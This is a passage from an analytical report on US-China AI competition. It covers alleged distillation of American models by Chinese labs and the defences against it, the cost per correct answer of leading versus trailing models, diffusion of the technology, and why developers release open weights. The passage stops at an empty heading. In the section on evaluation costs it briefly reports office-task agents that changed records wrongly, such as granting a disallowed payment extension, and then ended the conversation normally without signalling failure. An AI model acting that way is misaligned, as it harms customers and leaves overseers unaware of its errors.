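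The answers cost little compared with the research behind them. Assuming 5,000 output tokens per exchange and a price of $15 per million tokens, Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would have cost about $11 million. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute. The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but on the same assumptions, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would have cost only about $11,000.

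### The Chinese evidence and replies

The best evidence that does not come from the accusers is a Reuters review, published by The Straits Times in November, of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. The Shanghai Jiao Tong project from November 2024 turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate, refine and score training material for smaller Qwen models. A February 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents.

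These documents show that the practice is common and that some researchers describe it openly. They don't show how much it contributed to the largest Chinese models, because most published examples involve smaller ones. Chinese government documents encourage distillation for industry but don't tell companies to use American models.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the day after it appeared. It said the accusations had no basis in fact or law and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry added that American companies' own research reports describe extensive distillation of Chinese models. It also complained that some American companies impose unfair terms, including overly broad geographic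 restrictions, according to *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet.

The charge of double standards is fair with regard to the technique but weaker with regard to permission, because Chinese developers invite anyone to use their open-weight models, while Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Moonshot denies the substance of the accusation and attributes Kimi K3's gains to architectural changes.

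Whether any of this is theft depends on what the developers took and how they got it. Reuters notes that distillation itself is legal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to train competing models, but breaking a contract isn't the same as stealing property. Copyright gives the two companies little protection, because American law requires a human author. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* observes that Anthropic is in an awkward position on copyright, since music publishers are suing it for training Claude on their lyrics and it argues that this was fair use.

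A trade secrets claim would be more plausible for hidden reasoning than for answers that any customer can buy. Obtaining access by fraud would be unlawful whatever the developer did with the answers. At a meeting in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions that month. By mid-October, the US government had not put any of the companies on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

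### Defences and their cost to other users

Leading developers hide most of their models' reasoning and show customers a summary or only the answer. This deprives competitors of the most useful training material, but it also prevents customers from checking how a model reached its conclusion and makes it harder for outside researchers to study whether a model's stated reasoning matches its actual reasoning. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic restricted users' ability to change earlier parts of a conversation. Programmers who edit conversations to correct mistakes or shorten long sessions could lose a useful tool.

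Account checks also burden people with no connection to a rival developer. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because it found that distillers exploited those programmes most often. Students and small companies may find it harder than large customers to prove their identity.

Detection systems look for large numbers of similar requests aimed at a few valuable skills. Even an accurate system would flag many innocent users if distillers are rare. Suppose 100 accounts in a million belong to distillers, and the system catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It would flag about 1,000 innocent accounts, or about ten for every distiller account it caught.

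Mistaking a legitimate user for a distiller matters more if the developer responds secretly. The advisory recommends that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that developers can limit the depth of reasoning or switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them. Like distillers, independent testers send thousands of similar questions about one skill. If a developer mistook testers for distillers, the testers could unknowingly publish results for a weaker model.

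The defences seem to be having some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report from late November, cites people familiar with the companies who say that safeguards have slowed both Zhipu and Moonshot. One of them says Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use. One leader's defence is therefore much less useful if another strong model remains available. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share information about distillation attempts.

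### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Distillation on the alleged scale cannot have replaced pre-training. If each averaged 5,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 755 billion tokens, or 2% of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro. A language model's answers also do not reveal the methods DeepSeek uses to reduce memory and computation.

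In post-training, by contrast, small amounts of data can have a large effect. Anthropic says its experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than Chinese developers collected. The experiments with R1 and Gemini support this, at least for mathematics. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes a similar distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects defences against distillation to slow intermediate releases first, and limits on compute to have a major effect on the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

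The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a developer gained from them. Alibaba accounts for about three-quarters of the nearly 200 million exchanges that Anthropic has linked to suspected distillation, yet Moonshot had the best Chinese model in November. The count includes only the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic detected. Also, training on a thousand well-chosen examples can improve a model almost as much as training on 59,000.

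Test results are also hard to interpret. DeepSeek V4 Pro did better on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's. Imitation could explain this, since student models improve most on tasks like those in their training data, but tuning to well-known tests could too. The delays at Zhipu and Moonshot are weaker evidence because they coincided with new limits on renting chips abroad. One source told Reuters that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was late partly because of the safeguards, but also expected the chip rules to delay it further.

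A direct test of distillation's effect would be to train two copies of a strong base model, one with the leader's answers and one without, and compare them on unfamiliar tasks. No one has published such a test for a model near the frontier, so the evidence does not yet show that distillation is the main reason the gap is narrow. Distillation probably explains a substantial part of the followers' progress in reasoning and coding, but much less of the general knowledge and ability that their models acquire in pre-training.

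## Competing on price and speed of adoption

A developer that stays a few months behind the leader can still win customers if its model is cheap enough. How cheap it has to be depends largely on what happens when the model gets something wrong.

### When a cheaper, weaker model wins

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, compare models by the expected cost of one correct answer. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $s$, a user needs $1/s$ attempts on average, so a correct answer costs $c/s$. This treats wrong answers as harmless. If each failure also costs $L$, perhaps because someone has to repair the damage, the user pays for an average of $(1-s)/s$ failures before each success, and the full cost is

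$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{c + (1-s)L}{s}.$$

Suppose a leading model costs $1.00 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while a trailing model costs $0.20 and succeeds 70% of the time.

| Cost of each failure | Leading model, per success | Trailing model, per success |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | $1.11 | $0.29 |
| $2.60 | $1.40 | $1.40 |
| $5.00 | $1.67 | $2.43 |

The trailing model is the better buy as long as a failure costs less than $2.60. For any two models, with the better one labelled 1, the break-even point is

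$$L^* = \frac{c_1 s_2 - c_2 s_1}{s_1 - s_2}.$$

Checking the work has the same effect. If someone has to check every attempt but failures do no other harm, the two models cost the same per success when each check costs $2.60, or about two and a half minutes of a worker's time at $60 an hour. The cheap model therefore does best where software can do the checking, as with code that has a good set of tests, or where mistakes hardly matter, as with first drafts or sorting a large archive. The better model is worth its price for issuing refunds, changing insurance records or drafting contracts, because one mistake there can cost far more than the model. Many companies have both kinds of work. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says companies decide for each workload whether to pay for a closed model, Tom's Hardware reports.

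A weak model's price may not matter on hard tasks, because the model almost never succeeds at them. Erol and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and assumed that a human expert would take over wherever that was cheaper. Adding two-digit numbers cost $0.00005 per problem with Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B and $0.019 with OpenAI's o1, nearly 400 times as much. On competition mathematics, a problem cost $15.33 with the small model and $2.85 with o1.

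The formula also assumes that a user can keep trying until the model succeeds and can recognise success. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, and let each model try every task 20 times. Moonshot's Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, compared with 79% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Kimi K3 solved only 68 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts, while Opus 5 solved 241. A company that can spot and undo wrong results might therefore get more tasks done with Kimi K3, but one that acts on the first result would do better with Opus 5.

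Failures in this kind of work are hard to spot. In two-thirds of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues analysed, the model had changed some records and ended the conversation normally, with no error message from the last tool it used. In one case, a model gave an insurance customer a third payment extension, although it had just found that she had already used the two she was allowed. An employee would have to find that mistake before anyone could correct it.

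### Prices and measured costs in late 2026

AI companies charge by the token, with separate prices for the text a model reads (input) and the text it writes (output). Li and colleagues estimated the cost of each success using OpenRouter prices from 20 September. Their estimates include the price of failed attempts but not the damage those attempts would cause. The last column of the table adds $5 of damage per failure.

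| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Success rate | Cost per success | Cost if each failure does $5 of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $2.00 / $10.00 | 61.9% | $0.13 | $3.20 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | $1.25 / $7.50 | 65.4% | $0.13 | $2.78 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | $0.57 / $2.40 | 37.7% | $0.14 | $8.42 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | $2.10 / $10.95 | 57.4% | $0.24 | $3.96 |
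| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $5.00 / $25.00 | 58.3% | $0.29 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $5.00 / $25.00 | 66.5% | $0.48 | $2.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.04 / $2.08 | 43.3% | $0.51 | $7.07 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro has the lowest output price in the table but the highest cost per success. Once each failure does $5 of damage, the models' prices hardly matter, and ranking them by total cost gives almost the same order as ranking them by success rate. These results cover only one set of tasks, and most of the researchers worked or interned at Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models.

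The result for V4 Pro also depends on who runs the model. In May, DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its own service permanent, which brought the price per million tokens to $0.435 for input and $0.87 for output, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek makes its 75 percent discount permanent*. At those prices, the same work would have cost at most $0.21 per success. It could have cost much less, because DeepSeek charges less than half a cent per million tokens for cached input, which is input its servers have recently processed and stored. Li and colleagues used a price of 20 cents.

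Trailing models look better on coding. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, at less than a fifth of the cost per test. Software checks the answers on that benchmark, so it resembles work that suits a cheap model.

Leaders can cut prices too. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June at $5 for input and $30 for output. At those prices, Sol would have cost roughly $0.32 to $0.38 per success on the office tasks, more than Kimi K3. By September, OpenAI had cut Sol's price by at least 60%, and Sol cost about half as much per success as Kimi K3.

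On 30 July, OpenAI also cut the price of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have compared poorly with DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. In November, the OpenRouter price of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash fell by 83% in a day, to $0.05 and $0.20, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek raises R1 0528 prices, cuts V4.1 Flash prices* (2026). Customers gain from these price cuts whichever developer wins. They can switch easily because DeepSeek's service accepts requests in the formats OpenAI and Anthropic use. A trailing developer therefore cannot count on keeping the customers it attracts with a low price.

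DeepSeek had already put pressure on prices in 2025. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the price per token of reasoning models fell from 83 times that of ordinary models to about half of it within two quarters, and attributes the drop to DeepSeek's R1. The final ratio probably reflects which models the study compared more than the cost of reasoning, but a large fall in the premium for reasoning models is plausible.

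Price lists go out of date quickly. The OpenRouter input price of V4 Pro changed 47 times in 91 days, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts R1 0528 input price, raises V4 Pro input price* (2026), and moved between $0.53 and $1.28 in the last five days the article covers.

### Why token prices mislead

A task's cost depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as on the price of each. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight models on nine sets of tasks and compared every pair. In 22% of the comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more to use. In a later 2026 version with 12 sets of tasks, the share was 32%.

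Most of the reversals came from hidden reasoning, which companies charge for as output. On one competition problem that both models solved, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced about 1,000 tokens and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about 12,300. Gemini's answer cost 2.5 times as much, even though its output price was $3 per million tokens and GPT-5.2's was $14. When Chen and colleagues left out the cost of reasoning, 70% of the reversals disappeared.

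Chen and colleagues' data suggest that trailing models do save money, but less than their token prices imply. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had a combined input and output price about an eighth of Claude Opus 4.6's, which implies a saving of 88%. Running all the tasks cost $290 with Kimi K2.5 and $768 with Opus 4.6, a saving of 62%. These totals don't account for wrong answers, which can matter more than the bill. MiniMax-M2.5 had the smallest bill in Li and colleagues' tests, at $59, but it succeeded only 19 times in 10,140 attempts, at a cost of $3.13 per success.

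Different models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports that Alibaba's small Qwen-3.5-9B cost 29% more per request than OpenAI's GPT-5-nano despite a lower list price, partly because Qwen split the input into about twice as many tokens.

AI agents make token prices even harder to interpret, because they reread their earlier work at every step. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reviews studies of coding agents and finds that this rereading accounts for most of the cost, and that failed attempts cost more than successful ones. In one study, removing 38% of the text returned by an agent's tools raised the bill by 7%, because the agent took extra steps to recover the missing information. In another, using the same model, the cost of a finished software feature varied about 2.5-fold depending on the software that controlled the agent.

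Some models also waste more steps than others. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that in the more expensive models it tested, about half of all file operations repeated an earlier operation on the same file. Those models included Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, so the problem is not limited to trailing developers. A buyer learns more from running 50 of its own tasks on each model than from comparing price lists.

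### Spreading a technology or inventing it

Governments care about price partly because cheap AI spreads faster. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries gain lasting power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, more by spreading it through the whole economy than by inventing it first. Ding's historical cases include the rise of the United States before the First World War. Germany led in chemicals, but American industry used new machine tools across many more sectors, helped by a large supply of trained mechanical engineers.

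A country can gain more from using AI widely than from having a better model. Suppose the leading country's AI halves the time needed for the tasks it can help with, but firms use it for only 10% of their work. The country saves 5% of its working time. If a trailing country's AI saves 40% of the time on each task but firms use it for 30% of their work, that country saves 12%. A six-month lag in capability would also matter little if firms took several years to reorganise around the technology.

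Ding thinks that people who compare only the two countries' inventions overrate China. In a paper quoted by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, he says a rising power with strong innovation but weak diffusion has a "diffusion deficit" and is less likely to keep rising than its inventions suggest. He puts China in that category. Others see China's AI policy as an attempt to win through diffusion. Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire call it "diffusion-forward" in the title of a forthcoming paper. According to the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, the paper argues that the idea of an AI race has obscured what the two countries are competing over. The two views are compatible, since a government may push hardest for diffusion because its economy has been bad at it.

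The main objection to applying Ding's theory to AI is that frontier models may speed up their own development. Electricity had to reach thousands of factories before it changed the economy, but an AI model that does research is useful as soon as its developer has it. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and its models make its research 50% faster. In a year, it would make 18 months of ordinary progress. If the follower's research stayed at the old speed, the lead would grow to 12 months, even if the leader had no outside customers. The follower would also have help from AI, though from weaker models, so the lead would probably grow more slowly.

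Armed forces may not need to wait for a new model to spread widely either. Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a new model's military capabilities in weeks. That seems optimistic, because armed forces usually take a long time to test equipment and train people to use it, but a few specialist units could adopt a model faster than a whole economy could.

Which view is right depends on how much AI systems speed up AI research. If the effect is small, a country that is six months behind but adopts quickly could gain more from AI than the leader does. If the effect is large and lasts, the capability gap could eventually become too wide for fast adoption to offset. Adoption would still help the leader, because paying customers finance the compute for its research.

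### Evidence on adoption

China's best-known adoption policy is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in a directive in August 2025. Its targets are a "penetration rate" for new smart devices and AI agents above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The targets are very ambitious, but they are not evidence of use. They are also loose enough that a phone with a built-in assistant could count towards them as easily as a factory that had redesigned its production around AI. Qian warns that American commentators often mistake goals in Chinese policy documents for capabilities that China already has. A better sign that AI+ was working would be a rise in the share of firms that use AI regularly, followed by higher output per worker in those firms.

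To compare business use of AI in China and the United States, researchers need to put the same question to similar firms. The US Census Bureau asks firms of all sizes whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, which gives a much lower figure than asking managers at large companies whether they have ever tried it. In 2024, the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research put the same questions to managers in several countries. In their survey, 83% of Chinese organisations and 65% of American ones used generative AI, but only 19% of the Chinese organisations said they had fully implemented it, compared with 24% of the American ones. These answers are two years old and self-reported, so they are a weak guide to 2026.

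Firms in the two countries may also adopt different types of AI. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the United States leads in software and AI agents, and China leads in physical AI such as robots. A survey of chatbot use would therefore miss much of what Chinese manufacturers are doing with AI. Anthropic says that companies have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed frontier models. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it sells closed models, but OpenRouter's revenue figures are consistent with it.

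Both governments also want other countries to use their developers' AI. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, American policy has shifted from denying China technology to competing over whose AI systems the world uses. Under its 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government aims to export chips, models, applications and technical standards to allies as one package. Like the AI+ targets, the plan sets out a government's goals and does not show what foreign customers have bought.

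The cost-per-success formula suggests that cheap models should do best where wages are low. Suppose an employee takes 15 minutes to fix a failure. At $40 an hour, each failure costs $10, and the better model in the earlier example is the cheaper choice. At $4 an hour, a failure costs only $1, so the weaker model becomes cheaper. This applies only where wages make up most of the cost of a failure. A faulty payment system, for example, could cost just as much in a poor country as in a rich one. Where it does apply, a trailing developer could build a large base of users abroad without matching the leader's quality, though its revenue from them might still be small.

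### Every user needs compute

A low-price strategy requires enough chips to serve the customers it attracts. Selling one more copy of an ordinary computer program costs almost nothing, but a language model uses computing time for every answer. Suppose a developer's chips can produce a trillion tokens a day, and it sells them all at $1 per million, earning $1 million a day. If it halves the price and demand doubles, it still has only a trillion tokens to sell, so its daily revenue falls to $500,000 and half the demand goes unmet.

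A developer with few chips could serve more people by taking chips away from research and training, but this would delay its next model. Suppose it uses 40% of its chips to serve customers. If demand doubled, serving them would take 80%, leaving 20% instead of 60% for everything else. A leader with ten times as many chips and the same number of customers would need 4% of its chips to serve the original demand and 8% after it doubled. Developers with few chips therefore have more difficulty sustaining low prices, even if their models are efficient.

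DeepSeek designed V4 to use less memory and computation, so each chip can serve more users, which probably explains part of its low price. But weaker models need more attempts. On the office tasks, V4 Pro needed 2.3 attempts per success on average and Claude Opus 5 needed 1.5, so V4 Pro would have to use about a third less compute per attempt to match Opus 5's compute per success. Long hidden reasoning also adds to the compute needed. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) finds that in a typical run with reasoning switched on, about 95% of the spending on generated tokens goes to reasoning and the rest to the answer.

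Subsidies don't solve the problem either, because a government or a patient investor can cover a loss on every token but cannot quickly buy chips that export controls keep off the market. The same shortage limits AI+. If Chinese firms adopted AI agents as fast as the government hopes, those agents would compete with Chinese developers' research for the country's chips unless supply grew as quickly.

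A trailing developer can avoid some of this burden by publishing its model's weights and letting cloud companies or customers supply the chips. It then reaches users it could not have served itself, but the companies that run the model collect most of the payments.

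## Why trailing developers release their models openly

A shortage of compute is one of several reasons for a trailing developer to give away a model that was expensive to train. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Three days later it stopped accepting new chatbot subscribers because demand was overloading its chips, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026). On 27 July it published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware could run K3 without using Moonshot's chips.

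### What the developer gets in return

A little-known company can attract attention by releasing its models openly. *Kimi's Tightrope*, by Webster and Xu, reports that Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and drew so little interest that the company opened the weights of later ones. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found its open models cheap and effective. By June 2026, its annual recurring revenue had reached $300 million, and it was planning to sell shares to the public.

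Open weights also reassure customers who won't send confidential data to an outside company, especially one in a rival country, because they can download the model and process the data on their own machines. Hugging Face (2026), the company behind the main website for sharing AI models, points out that governments can adapt an open model under their own laws and run it on domestic hardware. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, is building its flagship model on Alibaba's Qwen.

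This trust has limits, because a model's weights don't reveal what data it was trained on. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, none of which included the full account of training data that the usual definition of open source requires. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) describes organisations that could not use Chinese models, even on their own machines, for branding or compliance reasons.

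Other people improve an open model at their own expense by fine-tuning it (training it a little further for a particular task), adapting it to other chips and reporting its faults. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) finds that language-model researchers became significantly more active after Meta released LLaMA. The developer can build the best of this work into its next model, although its rivals can do the same. Publishing may also help with recruitment, since many researchers want public credit for their work, but there is little data on how much it helps.

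Some developers sell a complement, a product that people buy more of when models are cheap. Alibaba rents out cloud computers, and Nvidia sells the chips that models run on. In October 2026, Nvidia released open models that companies can run on their own servers, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. In the data behind *Open Sourcing GPTs*, for-profit organisations were 14–18% less likely than others to release a model openly, but the largest technology companies were 20% more likely to do so than other for-profits. Complements would explain that difference, though large companies can also afford to give more away.

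### How a free model limits the leader's price

Suppose a user values the leader's answer at $10 and the open model's at $8, and running the open model costs $0.50. The open model leaves the user $7.50 better off, so the leader can charge at most $2.50. At any higher price, the user would gain more from the open model. In general, if $v_L$ and $v_O$ are the values of the two answers and $c$ is the cost of running the open model, the leader's price $p$ must satisfy

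$$p \le v_L - v_O + c.$$

If the open model improves modestly, so that each of its answers is worth $9, the leader can charge at most $1.50. If each answer costs the leader $1 to produce, its profit per answer falls by two-thirds, from $1.50 to $0.50.

A closed model would hurt the leader less than an open one. Suppose the trailing developer kept its model closed and charged $3 for an answer worth $8 to the user. The user would gain $5, and the leader could charge up to $5 for its own answer. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can sell the model, and competition between these companies pushes the price towards the running cost. The developer also cannot raise the price of that model later.

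Lower profits for the leader benefit a trailing developer only indirectly. The leader has less to spend on compute, and companies that buy AI pay less for it. All of the leader's rivals and all buyers share these benefits, but only the developer that releases the model pays to train it. A start-up is therefore unlikely to open a model for this reason alone, though a government or a large company that uses a great deal of AI might.

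A Letter a Day, an investment newsletter, argues that open models already cap what closed developers can charge. Data from 2025 suggest that the cap was loose. The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* reports that closed models on OpenRouter cost six times as much on average as competing open ones and still handled about 80% of usage. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, the economists who collected the data, think users could have saved about 70% by switching to open models that were at least as good. Some users may not have known about these models or may have found switching troublesome. Others may have had work in which mistakes are expensive, so the leader's answer was worth much more to them. OpenAI's steep price cuts in the summer of 2026 look more like what the formula predicts.

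### Why release becomes less attractive near the front

The formula also limits what a trailing developer can charge if it keeps its model closed. Suppose the best free model is still worth $8 per answer and costs $0.50 to run. A closed model worth $8.20 can sell for at most $0.70. If it also costs $0.50 to run, its developer earns at most $0.20 per answer and gives up little by publishing the weights. With the same running cost, the developer of a model worth $9.50 can charge up to $2 and earn up to $1.50 per answer, so it would give up much more by publishing.

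*Open Sourcing GPTs* treats the decision similarly. A firm looks at the quality of the best open model before deciding whether to build a new one. If it builds one, it can either open the model permanently or keep it closed for a time, collecting revenue but forgoing other people's improvements. A model near the frontier also contains methods that rivals may not have worked out, and possibly dangerous capabilities that no open model has yet.

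Meta's record largely fits this account. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model in March 2023, when Meta was sharing them only with approved applicants, and that Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download that July. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that AI was so competitive that opening a model wasn't "giving away a massive advantage", according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* In April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick scored only 18 on the Artificial Analysis index. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark scored 52, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta kept its weights private, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. By August 2026, Zuckerberg was calling even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" in Meta's *The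 Future is for Everyone*.

Meta has since openly released models that are not its best. In August it released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* reports that Meta announced the closed Muse Wonder models on 12 October and released Muse Spark Open three days later. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said the company generally doesn't release its most advanced technology openly, for security and performance reasons.

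Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 all beat Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*. Meta therefore gave away little coding ability that it could have sold at a premium. But progress towards the front may not fully explain why Meta kept other models closed. It had spent heavily on a new research team and data centres, and might have wanted to charge for the results wherever they ranked.

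Alibaba is a harder case. In 2025 it opened Qwen models with up to 235 billion parameters and kept the larger Qwen3-Max closed, as the theory would suggest. But three days after Kimi K3 appeared, it announced Qwen3.8-Max, which it ranked second only to Claude Fable 5, and promised to publish the weights. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max* (2026) notes that Alibaba had never before released the weights of a Max model. If Alibaba's ranking is right, it promised to open its best model just when it had come closest to the leaders.

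The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* suggests that Alibaba wanted to disrupt K3's momentum. The pricing formula points to a motive. Moonshot had promised to publish K3's weights, so a closed Qwen model of similar quality would soon have earned little, but an open one could still bring customers to Alibaba's cloud. A developer's decision to release a model openly may therefore depend more on its distance from the best free model than on its distance from the frontier. Baidu's chief executive had argued for closed models, but the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025, after free competitors became good.

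Moonshot released K3's weights, but with a delay and commercial restrictions. For the first eleven days, the model was available only through Moonshot's own service. The licence lets companies use K3 internally for free, but a business that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. In late August, Moonshot was negotiating to share K3 revenue with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Slashdot's *China's Moonshot In Talks With Microsoft, Amazon, Google Over K3 Revenue Sharing* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. TMTPost's *免费的代价* ("The price of free") describes Zhipu and MiniMax also turning their open licences into a way to charge.

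Licence fees weaken the pressure on the leader. If hosting companies had to pay Moonshot $1 per answer, the leader's maximum price in the first example would rise from $2.50 to $3.50. Licence fees also give the US government something to regulate. Webster and Xu cite Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks courts might treat a plain download as information that the government cannot easily block. The government can more easily block a contract with Moonshot, because it is a business transaction.

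Leaders open models too, usually ones that don't compete with their main products. OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 were its first open-weight language models since 2019. The larger one was good at reasoning but correctly answered only 16.8% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with about 50% for GPT-5.1, so most paying customers had good reason to stay with OpenAI's paid models. Stanford researchers cited in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* see the release as a direct response to Chinese competition. Leaders can use free models against followers, just as followers use them against leaders, because a free model reduces what customers will pay for anything of similar quality.

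### Many users, little revenue

The same Stanford analysis found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than American developers' 15.8%. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models, and 63% of newly uploaded fine-tuned models were built on Chinese models. Fine-tuned models are better evidence of influence than downloads, because making one takes further work, while a downloaded model may never be used.

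Open-weight models grew from about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025 to a majority, according to NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, a summary of Mozilla's data from July 2026. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts their share at 69.1% of the tokens he could classify as open or closed.

| Period | Open-weight share of OpenRouter tokens | Open-weight share of OpenRouter revenue | Source |
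|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | about 20% | about 4% | MIT Sloan |
| late 2025 | about a third | not reported | NeuronFeed |
| mid-2026 | 69% | not reported | Tunguz |

Mozilla says that open models power a third of real-world AI usage but capture only 4% of the revenue. The 4% is very probably out of date, as it appears to come from the summer of 2025, when open models' usage share was closer to 20%. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, a 69% share of tokens would bring open models about 27% of the revenue (69.1 / (69.1 + 6 × 30.9)). This is a rough estimate, since prices for both open and closed models have changed.

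OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's spending on running AI models, and it attracts people who like to switch between models. Its data also omit companies that run open models on their own machines and so pay no model provider. Even when users pay, the money may go to a hosting company rather than the model's developer. Moonshot's revenue of $300 million a year is less than 0.5% of Anthropic's. In Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay*, Counterpoint Research analyst Wei Shen calls an open model "a powerful distribution strategy" but not "a complete business model".

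### Models too large for most users

Few people who download Kimi K3 can run it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a chip with 144 gigabytes of memory could hold less than a tenth of its files. The 64 chips in Mozilla's set-up would cost about $2.6 million at $40,000 each. vLLM, a popular program for running models, can run Kimi K3 on eight of Nvidia's GB300s, which have much more memory, but serving many customers requires several such groups.

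Mixture-of-experts models reduce the computation needed but not the memory, so they suit a developer that can spread the cost of the memory over thousands of users. Someone running such a model alone has to pay for all of it. Moonshot's earlier K2 Thinking took up more than 600 gigabytes. One enthusiast ran a compressed version on a personal computer at half a token per second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would have taken about 33 minutes.

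Developers make smaller open models for people with ordinary hardware. Ruiz and Patel report in *OpenAI’s open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai* that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on one H100 chip and gpt-oss-20b on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Muse Spark Open runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. These models are less capable than K3, so a person who wants the best open model usually has to rent it. K3's size also makes its licence easier to enforce, because most users will get the model from a company large enough for Moonshot to find and charge.

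### What a release does to other developers

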